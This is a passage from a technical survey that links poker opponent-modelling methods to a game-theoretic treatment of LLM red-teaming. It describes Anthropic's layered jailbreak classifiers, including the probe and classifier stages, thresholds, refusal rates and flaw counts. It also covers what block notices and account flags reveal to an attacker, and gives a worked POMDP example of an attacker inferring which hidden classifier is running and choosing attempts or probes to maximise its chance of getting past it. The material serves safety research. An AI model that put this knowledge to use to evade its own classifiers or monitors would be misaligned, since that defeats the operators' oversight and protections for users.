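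One backward pass is enough because the frontier values never change. In the game with the ten-point gift, the playouts would show that two Tails are worth ten points, so the search would choose Tails.

Milec and colleagues tested this on Battleships with a 2 × 2 board and a single one-square ship. The opponent shoots at random but always leaves the top-left square until last, so a player who hides the ship there always wins. Continual depth-limited best response scored 0.25, the value of the game, when its search included one or two of the opponent's future moves. It needed three to find the winning strategy. Adapting Beyond Depth-limit won every game even when it looked only one move ahead.

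They also built four simple opponents for Leduc hold'em. The player's portfolio contained just two strategies, one that only checks and folds and one that bets or calls whenever it can.

| Opponent | Rational play assumed beyond frontier | Model used beyond frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Checks or folds in round 1, bets or calls in round 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Bets or calls in round 1, checks or folds in round 2 | 5 | 5 |
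| Like the first, but folds to certain bets in round 2 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Like the second, with the same change | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000 random strategies (average) | 2.475 ± 0.016 | 2.536 ± 0.015 |

The model helped most when the opponent's main mistakes came late. Against random strategies, which make mistakes everywhere, it added less than 3%.

The largest test was a 5 × 5 game of Battleships with two 2 × 2 ships and more than 10^50 possible histories. The opponent again left the top-left corner until last, and the search correctly placed a ship there. When the opponent could sometimes shoot at the corner early, the search found the right placement in 83% of trials with one playout per frontier value, and in all 100 trials with five. The test shows that the method can run in a large game, but it covers only one decision against an opponent with one obvious flaw.

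Milec and colleagues' claim that their method can exploit all of an opponent's mistakes is true of an idealised version whose portfolio contains every pure strategy that might be worth playing. For a 5 × 5 board with two smaller ships, that portfolio would contain about 10^25 strategies. With a short portfolio, the search can detect a late mistake only if at least one listed strategy takes advantage of it.

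A tester using this method would need a few ways to continue a session and a model of the target that it could run many times. It would need the model because playing out the rest of each session against the real target would make every simulated attempt a real one.

### Restricted Nash response

A best response to a model can fail badly if the model is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling demonstrated this for limit hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). They built a model of each of seven poker programs by watching it play, usually for five million hands, and counting its actions. They then computed a best response to each model in a simplified version of the game and played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium strategy.

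The near-equilibrium strategy beat one weak program, A60, by 93 thousandths of a small bet per hand, and the best response designed for A60 beat it by 2,170 thousandths. But the best responses designed for the other six programs all lost to A60.

Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response as a compromise. It is the player's equilibrium strategy in a modified game that begins with a chance move. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model. Otherwise, it can play however it likes, and it knows how the player is trying to exploit the model. The player doesn't know which opponent it faces. At p = 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

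In Rock-Paper-Scissors+ with a model that always chooses Rock, the solution changes twice as p rises:

| Probability p | Player's strategy | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 40% Rock, 40% Paper, 20% Scissors | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40% Rock, 60% Paper | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Above 0.8 | Always Paper | 1 | 2 |

The middle strategy gets 60% of the possible gain at a fifth of the risk. A player could also limit the risk to 0.4 by playing Paper in one game out of five and the equilibrium strategy in the rest, but this would gain only 0.2.

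Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response does at least as well against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable. If such a strategy did better against the model, it would also do at least as well when the opponent is free to choose. The player would then prefer it in the modified game, so the restricted Nash response couldn't have been a solution to that game.

For the poker test, they chose p so that each response would be exploitable by about 100 thousandths of a small bet in the simplified game. The averages in this table cover all eight opponents, and the near-equilibrium strategy's own average was 56:

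| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The restricted responses gave up most of the winnings from the two weakest programs but no longer lost heavily to the others. Johanson and colleagues also built a player that switched among four of these responses according to which was winning. It beat two unfamiliar competition programs by more than the near-equilibrium strategy did, while a similar player that used best responses did poorly.

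### Limiting the risk in a depth-limited search

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý combined this idea with depth-limited search in their 2021 paper. If G is the gain against the model, the exploitability of their strategy is at most

G × p/(1 − p),

plus terms for errors in the value function and the solver. Without those errors, the bound follows from the modified game. There, the player's expected gain is p times G minus (1 − p) times its exploitability. An equilibrium strategy would gain at least 0, so the best strategy can't do worse than that.

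The gadgets from equilibrium search don't work well here, because a player who is exploiting a model accepts some extra risk and needs to know exactly how much. In one example, the true result of a risky move against a free opponent was −3. The re-solving gadget gave −3.5, which would make the search too cautious, and the max-margin gadget gave −2, which would make it too bold.

Milec and colleagues therefore keep every part of the game they have already searched and use the value function for branches that leave those parts. The tree grows with every search, which is manageable in poker and Goofspiel but not in a long game such as Stratego.

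In Leduc hold'em, the method often gained more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable. At p = 0.5, the bound allows exploitability as large as the gain, but measured exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. However, exploitability could exceed the gain when the value function was imperfect and the opponent was nearly optimal.

Adapting Beyond Depth-limit can also use any value of p. In the 2 × 2 Battleships game, it matched the restricted Nash response exactly, while the 2021 method gained nothing when it searched two moves ahead. In Leduc hold'em, its two-strategy portfolio was too small to produce an unexploitable strategy at any value of p.

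### Learning the model during play

All of these methods start with a model of the opponent. The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds one during a match and chooses p as it goes. It begins with an equilibrium strategy and records how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations, changing the model only when a frequency clearly differs from its equilibrium value. It then computes restricted responses for several values of p, calculates the exploitability of each, and plays one only if the result is within a set limit.

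This check doesn't depend on the model, so a wrong model can reduce the winnings but can't push the expected loss past the budget. In one test in Leduc hold'em, an opponent played badly until the program began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

Across 24 opponents, the program gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand by the end of 800-hand matches, compared with 1.169 for a best response to each opponent's true strategy. The difference is partly due to the budget of 0.15 chips per hand and partly to the time the program takes to learn. Li and Huang estimate that it needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%. Among 12 opponents with small errors spread throughout their play, the program found something to exploit in one opponent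 after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. The exploitability check requires computing a best response in the full game, which is practical only in small games.

Another approach is to train a network to adapt. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a poker network that takes previous hands as input. The network exploited weak opponents, including types it hadn't trained against, and did no worse against equilibrium strategies.

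An opponent may also change strategy partway through a match, which makes earlier observations misleading. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a program can depart from a reference strategy over a whole session, and estimates whether a departure would be worth more later. In a test with valuable opportunities late in the session, the program took 78% of them, while a version that considered only the current decision took 63%.

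## Red-teaming written as a game

Every search method covered so far needs a description of the game before it can start. For red-teaming, a researcher would have to write that description and make several choices that the rules of poker already settle.

### Players, moves and payoffs

The attacker is the tester together with its attacker program. The defender is the operator, the company that runs the target and can change its safeguards. The language model and the safety classifier are not players, because their behavior follows from choices the operator made when training them and setting thresholds. The judge isn't a player either, since its score is part of the payoff.

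| Element | Poker | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's moves | Fold, call, raise | Send an input, rewind the conversation, start a new session, stop |
| Defender's moves | Fold, call, raise | Answer, refuse, block, pass the request to another model, change the safeguards |
| Public observations | Bets and shared cards | The transcript, including any notices |
| Attacker's private state | Its cards | Its goal and its other sessions |
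| Defender's private state | Its cards | The classifier, its threshold, the system prompt, flags on the account |
| End of the game | A fold or the last bet | Success, an exhausted budget or a closed account |
| Payoff | Chips | The judge's score, less the cost of the attempts |

A system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to the language model, and users usually can't see it. The attacker can enter any text, and a later section covers how to reduce these inputs to a manageable set of moves.

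Poker has no equivalent of rewinding, which returns the red-teamer to an earlier point in the conversation. In an internal Anthropic test, an automated red-teamer had 400 turns and could restart or rewind after being blocked. Rewinding does not necessarily erase the operator's logs, so a history in this game has to include the abandoned attempts as well as the conversation that remains.

An attacker can also spread its attempts over several sessions, and the operator may not know that the sessions come from the same attacker. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. Linking two sessions lets the operator rule out some histories in its information set.

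The payoffs are harder to define than in poker. An operator loses when the target gives a harmful answer, when it refuses a harmless request, or when the checks cost too much. An attacker who wants only harmful answers gains nothing from the last two losses, so the game is not zero-sum, and equilibrium strategies don't have the guarantee they have in two-player poker. A tester who works for the operator ultimately wants a safer target, as the operator does, so a zero-sum model describes the attacker program's task better than the tester's interests.

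### The attacker's information set after two turns

Call the attacker's goal g and the hidden state of the safeguards θ. The attacker sends input x₁, receives response y₁, sends x₂ and receives y₂. Its information set is then

{(g, θ′, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) : safeguards in state θ′ could have returned y₁ to x₁ and then y₂ to x₂}.

Only θ′ varies, because the attacker knows everything else in the list.

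Suppose the threshold is either 0.5 or 0.7, and a flag on the account lowers it by 0.2. The classifier scores the first input at 0.4 and the second at 0.6. To keep the example simple, assume the attacker knows these scores and the language model answers everything the classifier lets through.

| Threshold | Account flag | Threshold in effect | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0.5 | Answered | Blocked |
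| 0.5 | Yes | 0.3 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 0.7 | No | 0.7 | Answered | Answered |
| 0.7 | Yes | 0.5 | Answered | Blocked |

If the attacker receives an answer and then a block, its information set contains the two histories in the first and last rows. The attacker could not tell them apart with any further input unless the flag changed, because both have the same threshold in effect.

The operator knows the threshold and the flag but not the goal. If the attacker could be looking for either harmful answers or harmless requests that the target wrongly refuses, and could have sent these two inputs with either goal, the public state contains four histories. In that state, each player has two information sets of two histories each. A value function like DeepStack's would take four probabilities as input, one for each goal and one for each remaining state of the safeguards.

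A real attacker doesn't know the scores, so it would also have to consider an unflagged account with a threshold of 0.7 and a second input that scored 0.8. Refusals by the language model itself would add more possibilities. The set of possibilities has no limit unless someone lists the possible safeguards.

### A deployed classifier system

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two generations of safeguards for the company's models. In the first, one classifier checked inputs and another checked outputs. Their training data came from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get past the safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

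Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the successor, which works in three steps:

1. While the language model writes its reply, a probe scores the exchange. The probe is a simple linear formula applied to the model's internal activations, so it adds almost no computation.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier scores the input and the reply together. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
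3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score, and the result determines whether it blocks the exchange.

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to −0.25, so the second stage can clear an exchange that the probe marked as suspicious. The user would receive an ordinary reply whether the second stage cleared the exchange or the probe never flagged it, and cannot tell from the reply alone which happened.

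The table compares this system with three earlier designs the researchers built and tested. The last column counts attacks that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Production requests refused | Serious flaws found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
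| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the language model, and describes its refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is just under a third compared with the 0.073% in the table, and the two designs in between refused less. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, a trial in which a system normally scores real traffic without acting on it. It is a share of all requests, including any the system was right to flag.

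The last column is based on few events. Testers found 13 serious flaws in the first design and one in the final system, in 198,000 attempts. If the final system had been no more robust than the first design, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one flaw or none.

### What the user can see

Some of Anthropic's later models pass flagged requests to a weaker model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry could go to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Software that calls the model directly gets the same refusal code whether a classifier blocks the request or the model itself refuses, but according to Anthropic's developer documentation,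 a block also comes with the category of the classifier responsible. An attacker who receives this category can rule out some of the histories in its information set.

Fable 5 initially also had a safeguard that weakened its responses to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling users, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Anthropic promised to make this safeguard visible within days of the release. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's reason for hiding it: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic added that invisible safeguards could be narrower and cause fewer false alarms.

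Every bet in poker is public, but a defender with an invisible safeguard can move without the attacker knowing, so an ordinary-looking answer may be the result of an intervention.

Other parts of the defender's state remain private. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the ways the company refines its safeguards, but doesn't specify what they are. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

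*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a further check after each reply, in which the model writes a short assessment of the conversation, including a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. An attacker could therefore receive a normal answer and still move up the review queue.

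Failed attempts can also cost money. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any output. In the game, each charge lowers the attacker's payoff.

The safeguards also change over time. In July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 after a reported bypass, and it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). In August, the company loosened its biology safeguards by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A game with fixed safeguards may suit a single session, but the operator may adapt during a test that lasts for weeks.

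### Published models

Several formal models of red-teaming keep only some of these elements. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) uses a Markov decision process, in which one agent plans with full knowledge of the current state. *DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state.

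Both players learn in the Red Teaming Game of Ma and colleagues, as they do in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026). *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) each present a model that combines hidden information with a defender who responds to the attacker.

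| Model | Hidden from the attacker | Does the defender adapt? | Equilibrium result | Look-ahead during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belaire and colleagues | Nothing in the formal state | No | None | None |
| Lu and colleagues | Files, internal logic, security settings | No | None | Heuristic tree search |
| Ma and colleagues | Nothing in the dialogue | During training | Training approaches a Nash equilibrium | None |
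| Liu and colleagues | The defender's reasoning | During training | Replies are safe on average | None |
| Wen and colleagues | Nothing in the formal game | During training | Every reply is safe | None |
| Huang and colleagues | The defence's logic | After every round | None | One step |
| Patil and colleagues | The defenders' private states | During the conversation | None | None; it follows a given plan |

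### Models with a fixed target

In Belaire and colleagues' model, the state is the conversation so far and an action is the attacker's next message. The target's reply is a random event with fixed probabilities, and a harm classifier supplies the reward. The attacker learns a value function that estimates how much harm a conversation will eventually produce.

If the target never changes, a hidden safety classifier is part of the environment, like any fixed opponent. But the learned values apply only to that target, because two targets can produce the same transcript and respond differently to the next message. A value function that takes only the transcript as input can't be accurate for both targets.

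Lu and colleagues make the hidden state explicit. Their attacker tests AI agents that use tools, and it keeps a structured record of the facts it has learned, such as account names and file locations. They call this record a belief state, but unlike a belief in poker, it has no probabilities, so it can't represent that a classifier is probably strict. The update rule only adds facts, so outdated ones stay in the record.

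The attacker chooses from a library of 1,986 prepared moves, using a tree search that backtracks after failures. Each move has a rating, computed in advance from its typical success rate and impact, that doesn't depend on what the attacker has learned about the target. The attacker receives a reward equal to this rating if the move succeeds and a fixed penalty if it fails.

### What the equilibrium results assume

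Ma and colleagues treat each sentence in a dialogue as a move in a zero-sum game, and both players see the whole dialogue. The attacker scores when the target's reply is toxic and the defender scores when it is not, so a defender that refused every request would never lose.

They thought counterfactual regret minimization would take too much computation on the dialogue tree, because it would have to search the whole vocabulary at every step of writing a sentence. Instead, they built a list of complete attacker models and a list of complete defender models. They calculated how each attacker did against each defender, solved the table of results for an equilibrium mixture, trained a new model for each side to do well against the other side's mixture, and repeated the process. Brown and colleagues built one of their continuation portfolios in a similar way, by adding best responses one at a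 time.

Ma and colleagues prove that this process approaches a Nash equilibrium if their bonus for varied attacks is concave and shrinks to zero, the weight on each new strategy falls fast enough, and each new strategy is close to a best response. In practice, they train language models with three billion parameters using reinforcement learning, which isn't guaranteed to find a strategy close to a best response.

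The mixtures also bring back hidden information. If each side picks a model at random and keeps it for the whole dialogue, its choice is hidden from the other side, like a private card, even though both sides can read every sentence.

Liu and colleagues use a game with one prompt and one reply. A single language model plays both roles, and each role's reasoning is hidden from the other. The defender gains h points for a safe reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains r for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and otherwise loses r. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. Refusing a harmless request earns the defender h − r, while answering it safely earns h + r, so refusing everything is no longer the best strategy.

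Their theorem concerns a simpler version in which a reward model, acting as the judge, scores each exchange between −1 and 1. The theorem assumes that a plain refusal always scores 0. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score in equilibrium must be at least 0. If some prompt led to a negative average, the attacker would switch to it, so in equilibrium every prompt has an average score of at least 0, which Liu and colleagues define as safe. The guarantee depends on the reward model, since a harmful reply that it scores as harmless would also count as safe. The actual training also uses rewards that the zero-sum theorem doesn't include, for correct formatting and for keeping the original intent of a request.

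An average of 0 can hide harmful replies. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt A, to which the best reply is a refusal. If it sent prompt B instead, half the time the defender would give a good answer, worth 1, and otherwise a harmful one, worth −1. The attacker gains nothing by switching to B, and the defender can't raise its score by improving its replies to B because the attacker never sends it. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though half the replies to B would be harmful.

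Wen and colleagues rule out such cases by using a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best reply to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. They assume that every prompt has some refusal or safe reply that scores at least 0, so a defender who always chooses the highest-scoring reply never chooses one that scores below 0.

This argument doesn't use the attacker's strategy. It shows that a defender that perfectly maximises the safety score would be safe by that score, but it doesn't show that training against an attacker produces such a defender. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable, and they approximate it by training the attacker and the defender in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns.

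Their training also involves hidden information that the formal game leaves out. The attacker starts from a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. The reward for refusing depends on the original request, but the defender sees only the rewritten one. Suppose the attacker sometimes turns both kinds of request into the same prompt, and a proportion q of those prompts were originally harmful requests. Under this part of the reward, refusing earns an average of r(2q − 1) and answering earns r(1 − 2q), so the defender should refuse only if q exceeds one half. The defender's best reply therefore depends on how the attacker rewrites requests, as a poker player's best response to a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs.

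### Hidden information with a responsive defender

The attacker in Huang and colleagues' model has a probability distribution over possible defences, which it updates using Bayes' rule (explained in the next section). It chooses the action with the highest expected payoff in the current round, and the defender then repairs the weaknesses the attacker found. The test ends when neither side finds anything new, a repair fails to run, the number of weaknesses stays the same for three rounds, or five rounds have passed.

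In practice, the attacker doesn't calculate these probabilities. The researchers reset it after each round, and the repaired system serves as its memory because the repairs rule out attacks that used to work.

Huang and colleagues also state that the attacker's uncertainty never increases. That holds only on average, and only if the defence stays the same. Suppose the attacker is 90% sure that a classifier is lenient, and a strict classifier is nine times as likely as a lenient one to block a given input. If the classifier blocks that input, the attacker will be only 50% sure that it is lenient.

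Patil and colleagues come closest to modeling hidden information on both sides. Their attacker asks several AI agents for pieces of information that are harmless separately but reveal a secret when combined. The attacker doesn't see the agents' private states, and the agents don't see what it already knows. The game ends once the attacker has enough information to infer the secret. The rewards can be zero-sum or include a benefit for answering harmless questions.

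In one defence, each agent estimates what the attacker knows before deciding whether to answer. Across three language models, these agents blocked 89–97% of sensitive requests, but only 53–62% of harmless tasks succeeded, compared with 64–76% for agents that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In another defence, the agents shared their records and any one of them could veto an answer. They blocked 86–90% of sensitive requests, and 66–70% of harmless tasks succeeded. Patil and colleagues compared specific defences without solving for an equilibrium, and they gave the attacker a correct plan so that poor planning wouldn't hide a leak.

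### Search with frontier values

None of these seven models combines a search of a few moves ahead with either DeepStack's frontier values, which depend on both players' ranges, or Modicum's portfolio of continuation strategies. Belaire and colleagues learn values for conversations but don't use them to search ahead. Lu and colleagues do search, but with ratings that don't account for what the defender might believe or how it might adapt. Ma and colleagues give each side a list of strategies, but each player chooses one for the whole dialogue instead of choosing again at a search frontier.

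## A hidden classifier that stays fixed and one that adapts

Testing a safety classifier that the tester cannot see is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) if the classifier stays the same during the test, and a game if the operator chooses its responses with the tester's plans in mind. A search needs only one value for each belief in a POMDP, but using the same kind of value in a game can produce wrong results.

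### Planning against a fixed classifier

A POMDP consists of hidden states, actions, rewards and observations, with probabilities for how the state changes and for what the agent then observes. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the example of a robot navigating an office building where some corridors look alike. If the robot reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every corridor that looked the same. It has to remember what it has done and seen, but it can condense that record into a belief, because a correctly updated belief contains all the information in the record about the hidden state.

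For a tester, the hidden state θ is the state of the safeguards, and μ(θ) is the probability the tester gives it. When input x brings response y, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

μ′(θ) = P(y | θ, x) μ(θ) / P(y | μ, x).

Here P(y | θ, x) is the probability of that response if the safeguards are in state θ. The denominator is the average of this probability over all possible states, weighted by the old belief. The update shifts probability toward states that made the response more likely.

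The value of a belief with n inputs left is

Vₙ(μ) = max over x of [r(μ, x) + Σ_y P(y | μ, x) Vₙ₋₁(μ_xy)],

where r(μ, x) is the expected immediate reward and μ_xy is the belief after input x and response y. With no inputs left the value is zero, so a program can start from the last input and work backwards.

A fixed classifier's responses depend only on its state and the input, so they don't change when the tester changes its plans. Every belief therefore has a single value, unlike positions in Kuhn poker.

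The belief can cover a very large number of states. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) takes the defender's side in a simulated attack on a network of 11 computers. The attacker follows a fixed strategy, so the defender's problem is a POMDP, with around 10^39 states. Le and Stadler approximate the belief with a particle filter, which tracks a sample of possible states instead of all of them. Their program outperformed the top method on the benchmark's leaderboard, although none of the leaderboard methods used a formal model.

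### An invented example

Suppose an attacker has two kinds of attempt, *a* and *b*, and the operator has two classifiers, A and B. These invented numbers are the probabilities that each attempt succeeds:

| Attempt | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| *b* | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The attacker sees only whether an attempt succeeded, and play ends at the first success. The operator picks classifier A with probability 3/8 or classifier B with probability 5/8, then keeps it for the whole test. The attacker knows these probabilities but not which classifier the operator picked.

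On the first attempt, *a* succeeds with probability 3/8 × 0.1 + 5/8 × 0.5 = 0.35, and *b* also succeeds with probability 0.35. If *a* fails, A becomes more likely, because *a* fails 90% of the time against A and only half the time against B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A rises from 0.375 to

0.375 × 0.9 / (0.375 × 0.9 + 0.625 × 0.5) = 0.519.

The attacker should now switch to *b*, which succeeds with probability 0.408, compared with 0.292 for another *a*. The probability of success over both attempts is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.408 = 0.615. If the operator instead redrew the classifier with the same odds before each attempt, the attacker would learn nothing about the second draw from the first failure and would succeed with probability 1 − 0.65² = 0.5775.

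Because a success ends the test, a plan for two attempts is just a list of what to try:

| Plan | Success against A | Success against B | Success at the 3/8 odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *a* | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| *a* and *b*, in either order | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.615 |
| *b*, *b* | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

### Why the value is convex

If q is the probability of A, the first plan in the table succeeds with probability 0.19q + 0.75(1 − q). All three plans give straight lines when plotted against q. The attacker picks the best plan for its belief, so the value at each q is the height of the highest line. The best plan is *a*, *a* when q is below 0.25, one of each up to about 0.55, and *b*, *b* above that. The maximum of several straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line joining two of its points.

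The same argument works for any number of states and inputs. A plan may be a tree that specifies what to do after each possible response, but its value at a belief is still a weighted average of its values in each state. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* showed that with a limited number of steps left, the best payoff is convex and made up of straight segments. Kaelbling and colleagues note that with no limit on the number of steps, it is still convex but may have infinitely many segments.

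Convexity means that free information never lowers the attacker's average chance of success. If, before its only attempt, the attacker is told which classifier is running, it uses *b* against A and *a* against B, and its probability of success rises from 0.35 to 3/8 × 0.6 + 5/8 × 0.5 = 0.5375. The attacker gains most from information when it is unsure what to do, and gains nothing when it is already certain of the classifier.

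### When a probe is worth an attempt

An attacker usually has to give something up to get information. Suppose a probe reveals the classifier but uses up an attempt and can't succeed itself. With two attempts, the attacker could probe and then make one informed attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.5375. Two ordinary attempts succeed with probability 0.615, so the attacker does better without probing. With two attempts, probing wouldn't help at any other odds either.

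With three attempts, probing first leaves two informed ones. Two *b*s succeed against A with probability 0.84 and two *a*s succeed against B with probability 0.75, for an average of 0.784. The best plan without a probe, two *a*s and one *b*, succeeds with probability 0.754. Probing is now worthwhile because the attempt it replaces adds less. A second attempt adds 0.265 to the probability of success, but a third adds only 0.139, while knowing the classifier adds 0.169 to the other two attempts' probability of success.

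This conclusion is sensitive to the initial probability of A and the accuracy of the probe. With three attempts, probing is worthwhile only if that probability is between about 0.23 and 0.73. At the 3/8 odds, a probe that sometimes named the wrong classifier would have to be right about 94% of the time to be worthwhile.

A POMDP treats probes like any other action. A failed *a* was an attempt to win, but it also shifted the attacker's belief towards A. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the balance between gathering information and acting on it with two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the right door gains 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Over a long series of rounds, the best policy is to listen until one side has been indicated two more times than the other. If listening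 is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to reach five.

An attacker program built on a language model may not strike this balance by itself. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the tiger problem. When the model saw only the latest observation, it opened a door at once in every trial and chose correctly in 32 of 40. Asking it to keep a written description of its belief made no difference. When a separate program calculated the probabilities and gave the model only those, it listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 of 40. But a later run of the same method succeeded in 21 of 25, so the true advantage may be smaller.

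They also tried a simulated network attack with 64 hidden states. Average returns were −5.40 with no belief, −2.80 with calculated probabilities and 7.87 with the written description, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The calculated probabilities also had the worst accuracy score of the three. These results don't support the abstract's claim of better returns and more accurate beliefs in both tasks, and they give little reason to think adding a belief calculator improves red-teaming.

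### An operator that chooses its classifier

Now suppose the operator can choose either classifier for a single attempt, without knowing which attempt is coming. If the attacker uses *a* with probability x, it succeeds with probability 0.6 − 0.5x against A and 0.2 + 0.3x against B. The operator will choose the classifier with the lower probability, so the attacker does best by making the two equal, at x = 1/2. The operator does best by choosing A with probability 3/8, which makes *a* and *b* equally good for the attacker. Both calculations give the attacker a success probability of 0.35, which is the value of the game.

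A one-move search that assigns each frontier position its equilibrium value gives both *a* and *b* a value of 0.35, so it can't distinguish the 50/50 mixture from always choosing *a*. This is the same failure as in Rock-Paper-Scissors+. An operator who knew that the attacker always chose *a* would use A and cut the success rate to 0.1. If chance had drawn the classifier at the same odds, the equal values would do no harm, because always choosing *a* would be as good as any other plan.

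A continuation portfolio with two entries, "use A" and "use B", corrects the search. The frontier value of *a* becomes the pair 0.1 and 0.5, and the value of *b* becomes 0.6 and 0.2. When the operator makes the same choice after both actions, the search has the whole payoff table and finds the 50/50 mixture. Against a classifier drawn by chance, the same two entries would have fixed probabilities, and the search would average over them.

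With two attempts, the result depends on how the operator behaves after a failure. Each column in this table begins with the 3/8 odds:

| Attacker's plan | Keeps the classifier | Redraws it | Switches to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *b* | 0.615 | 0.5775 | 0.48 |
| *a*, then *a* | 0.54 | 0.5775 | 0.675 |
| *a* or *b* at random each time | 0.5775 | 0.5775 | 0.5775 |

The attacker's best plan against a fixed classifier does worst if the operator expects *b* next and switches to B. But if the operator always switched to B, an attacker who knew this would use *a* twice. Such an operator reacts to events but doesn't adapt to the attacker's strategy, so the attacker still faces a POMDP, with a hidden state that changes. An operator that adapts would redraw at the 3/8 odds each time, which limits the attacker to 0.5775 whatever the attacker does. The attacker can guarantee the same 0.5775 by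 choosing at random.

An operator that must keep one classifier for both attempts should instead choose A with probability 1/4, which limits the attacker's probability of success to 0.61. In this example, then, being able to change classifiers lowers that probability by only about three percentage points.

### Beliefs that depend on the operator's strategy

After *a* fails, the attacker's belief that it will face A next is 0.519 if the operator keeps its classifier, 0.375 if it redraws and 0 if it switches to B. The attacker has seen the same thing in all three cases, so it can still apply Bayes' rule but now needs the operator's strategy as an input.

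Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, study games in which one player knows everything except the other's current move. With the attacker as the uninformed player, their equation for the value is

V(μ) = min over π_D, max over π_A of [r + γ Σ P(x, y) V(τ(μ, x, π_D, y))].

The operator's strategy is π_D and the attacker's is π_A. The expected reward r depends on both. The discount factor γ is below 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards, and the function τ updates the belief. Apart from the discount factor, which a POMDP can also use, this equation differs from the POMDP equation in that the operator minimises over its strategies and τ depends on π_D. The value is still convex in the attacker's belief.

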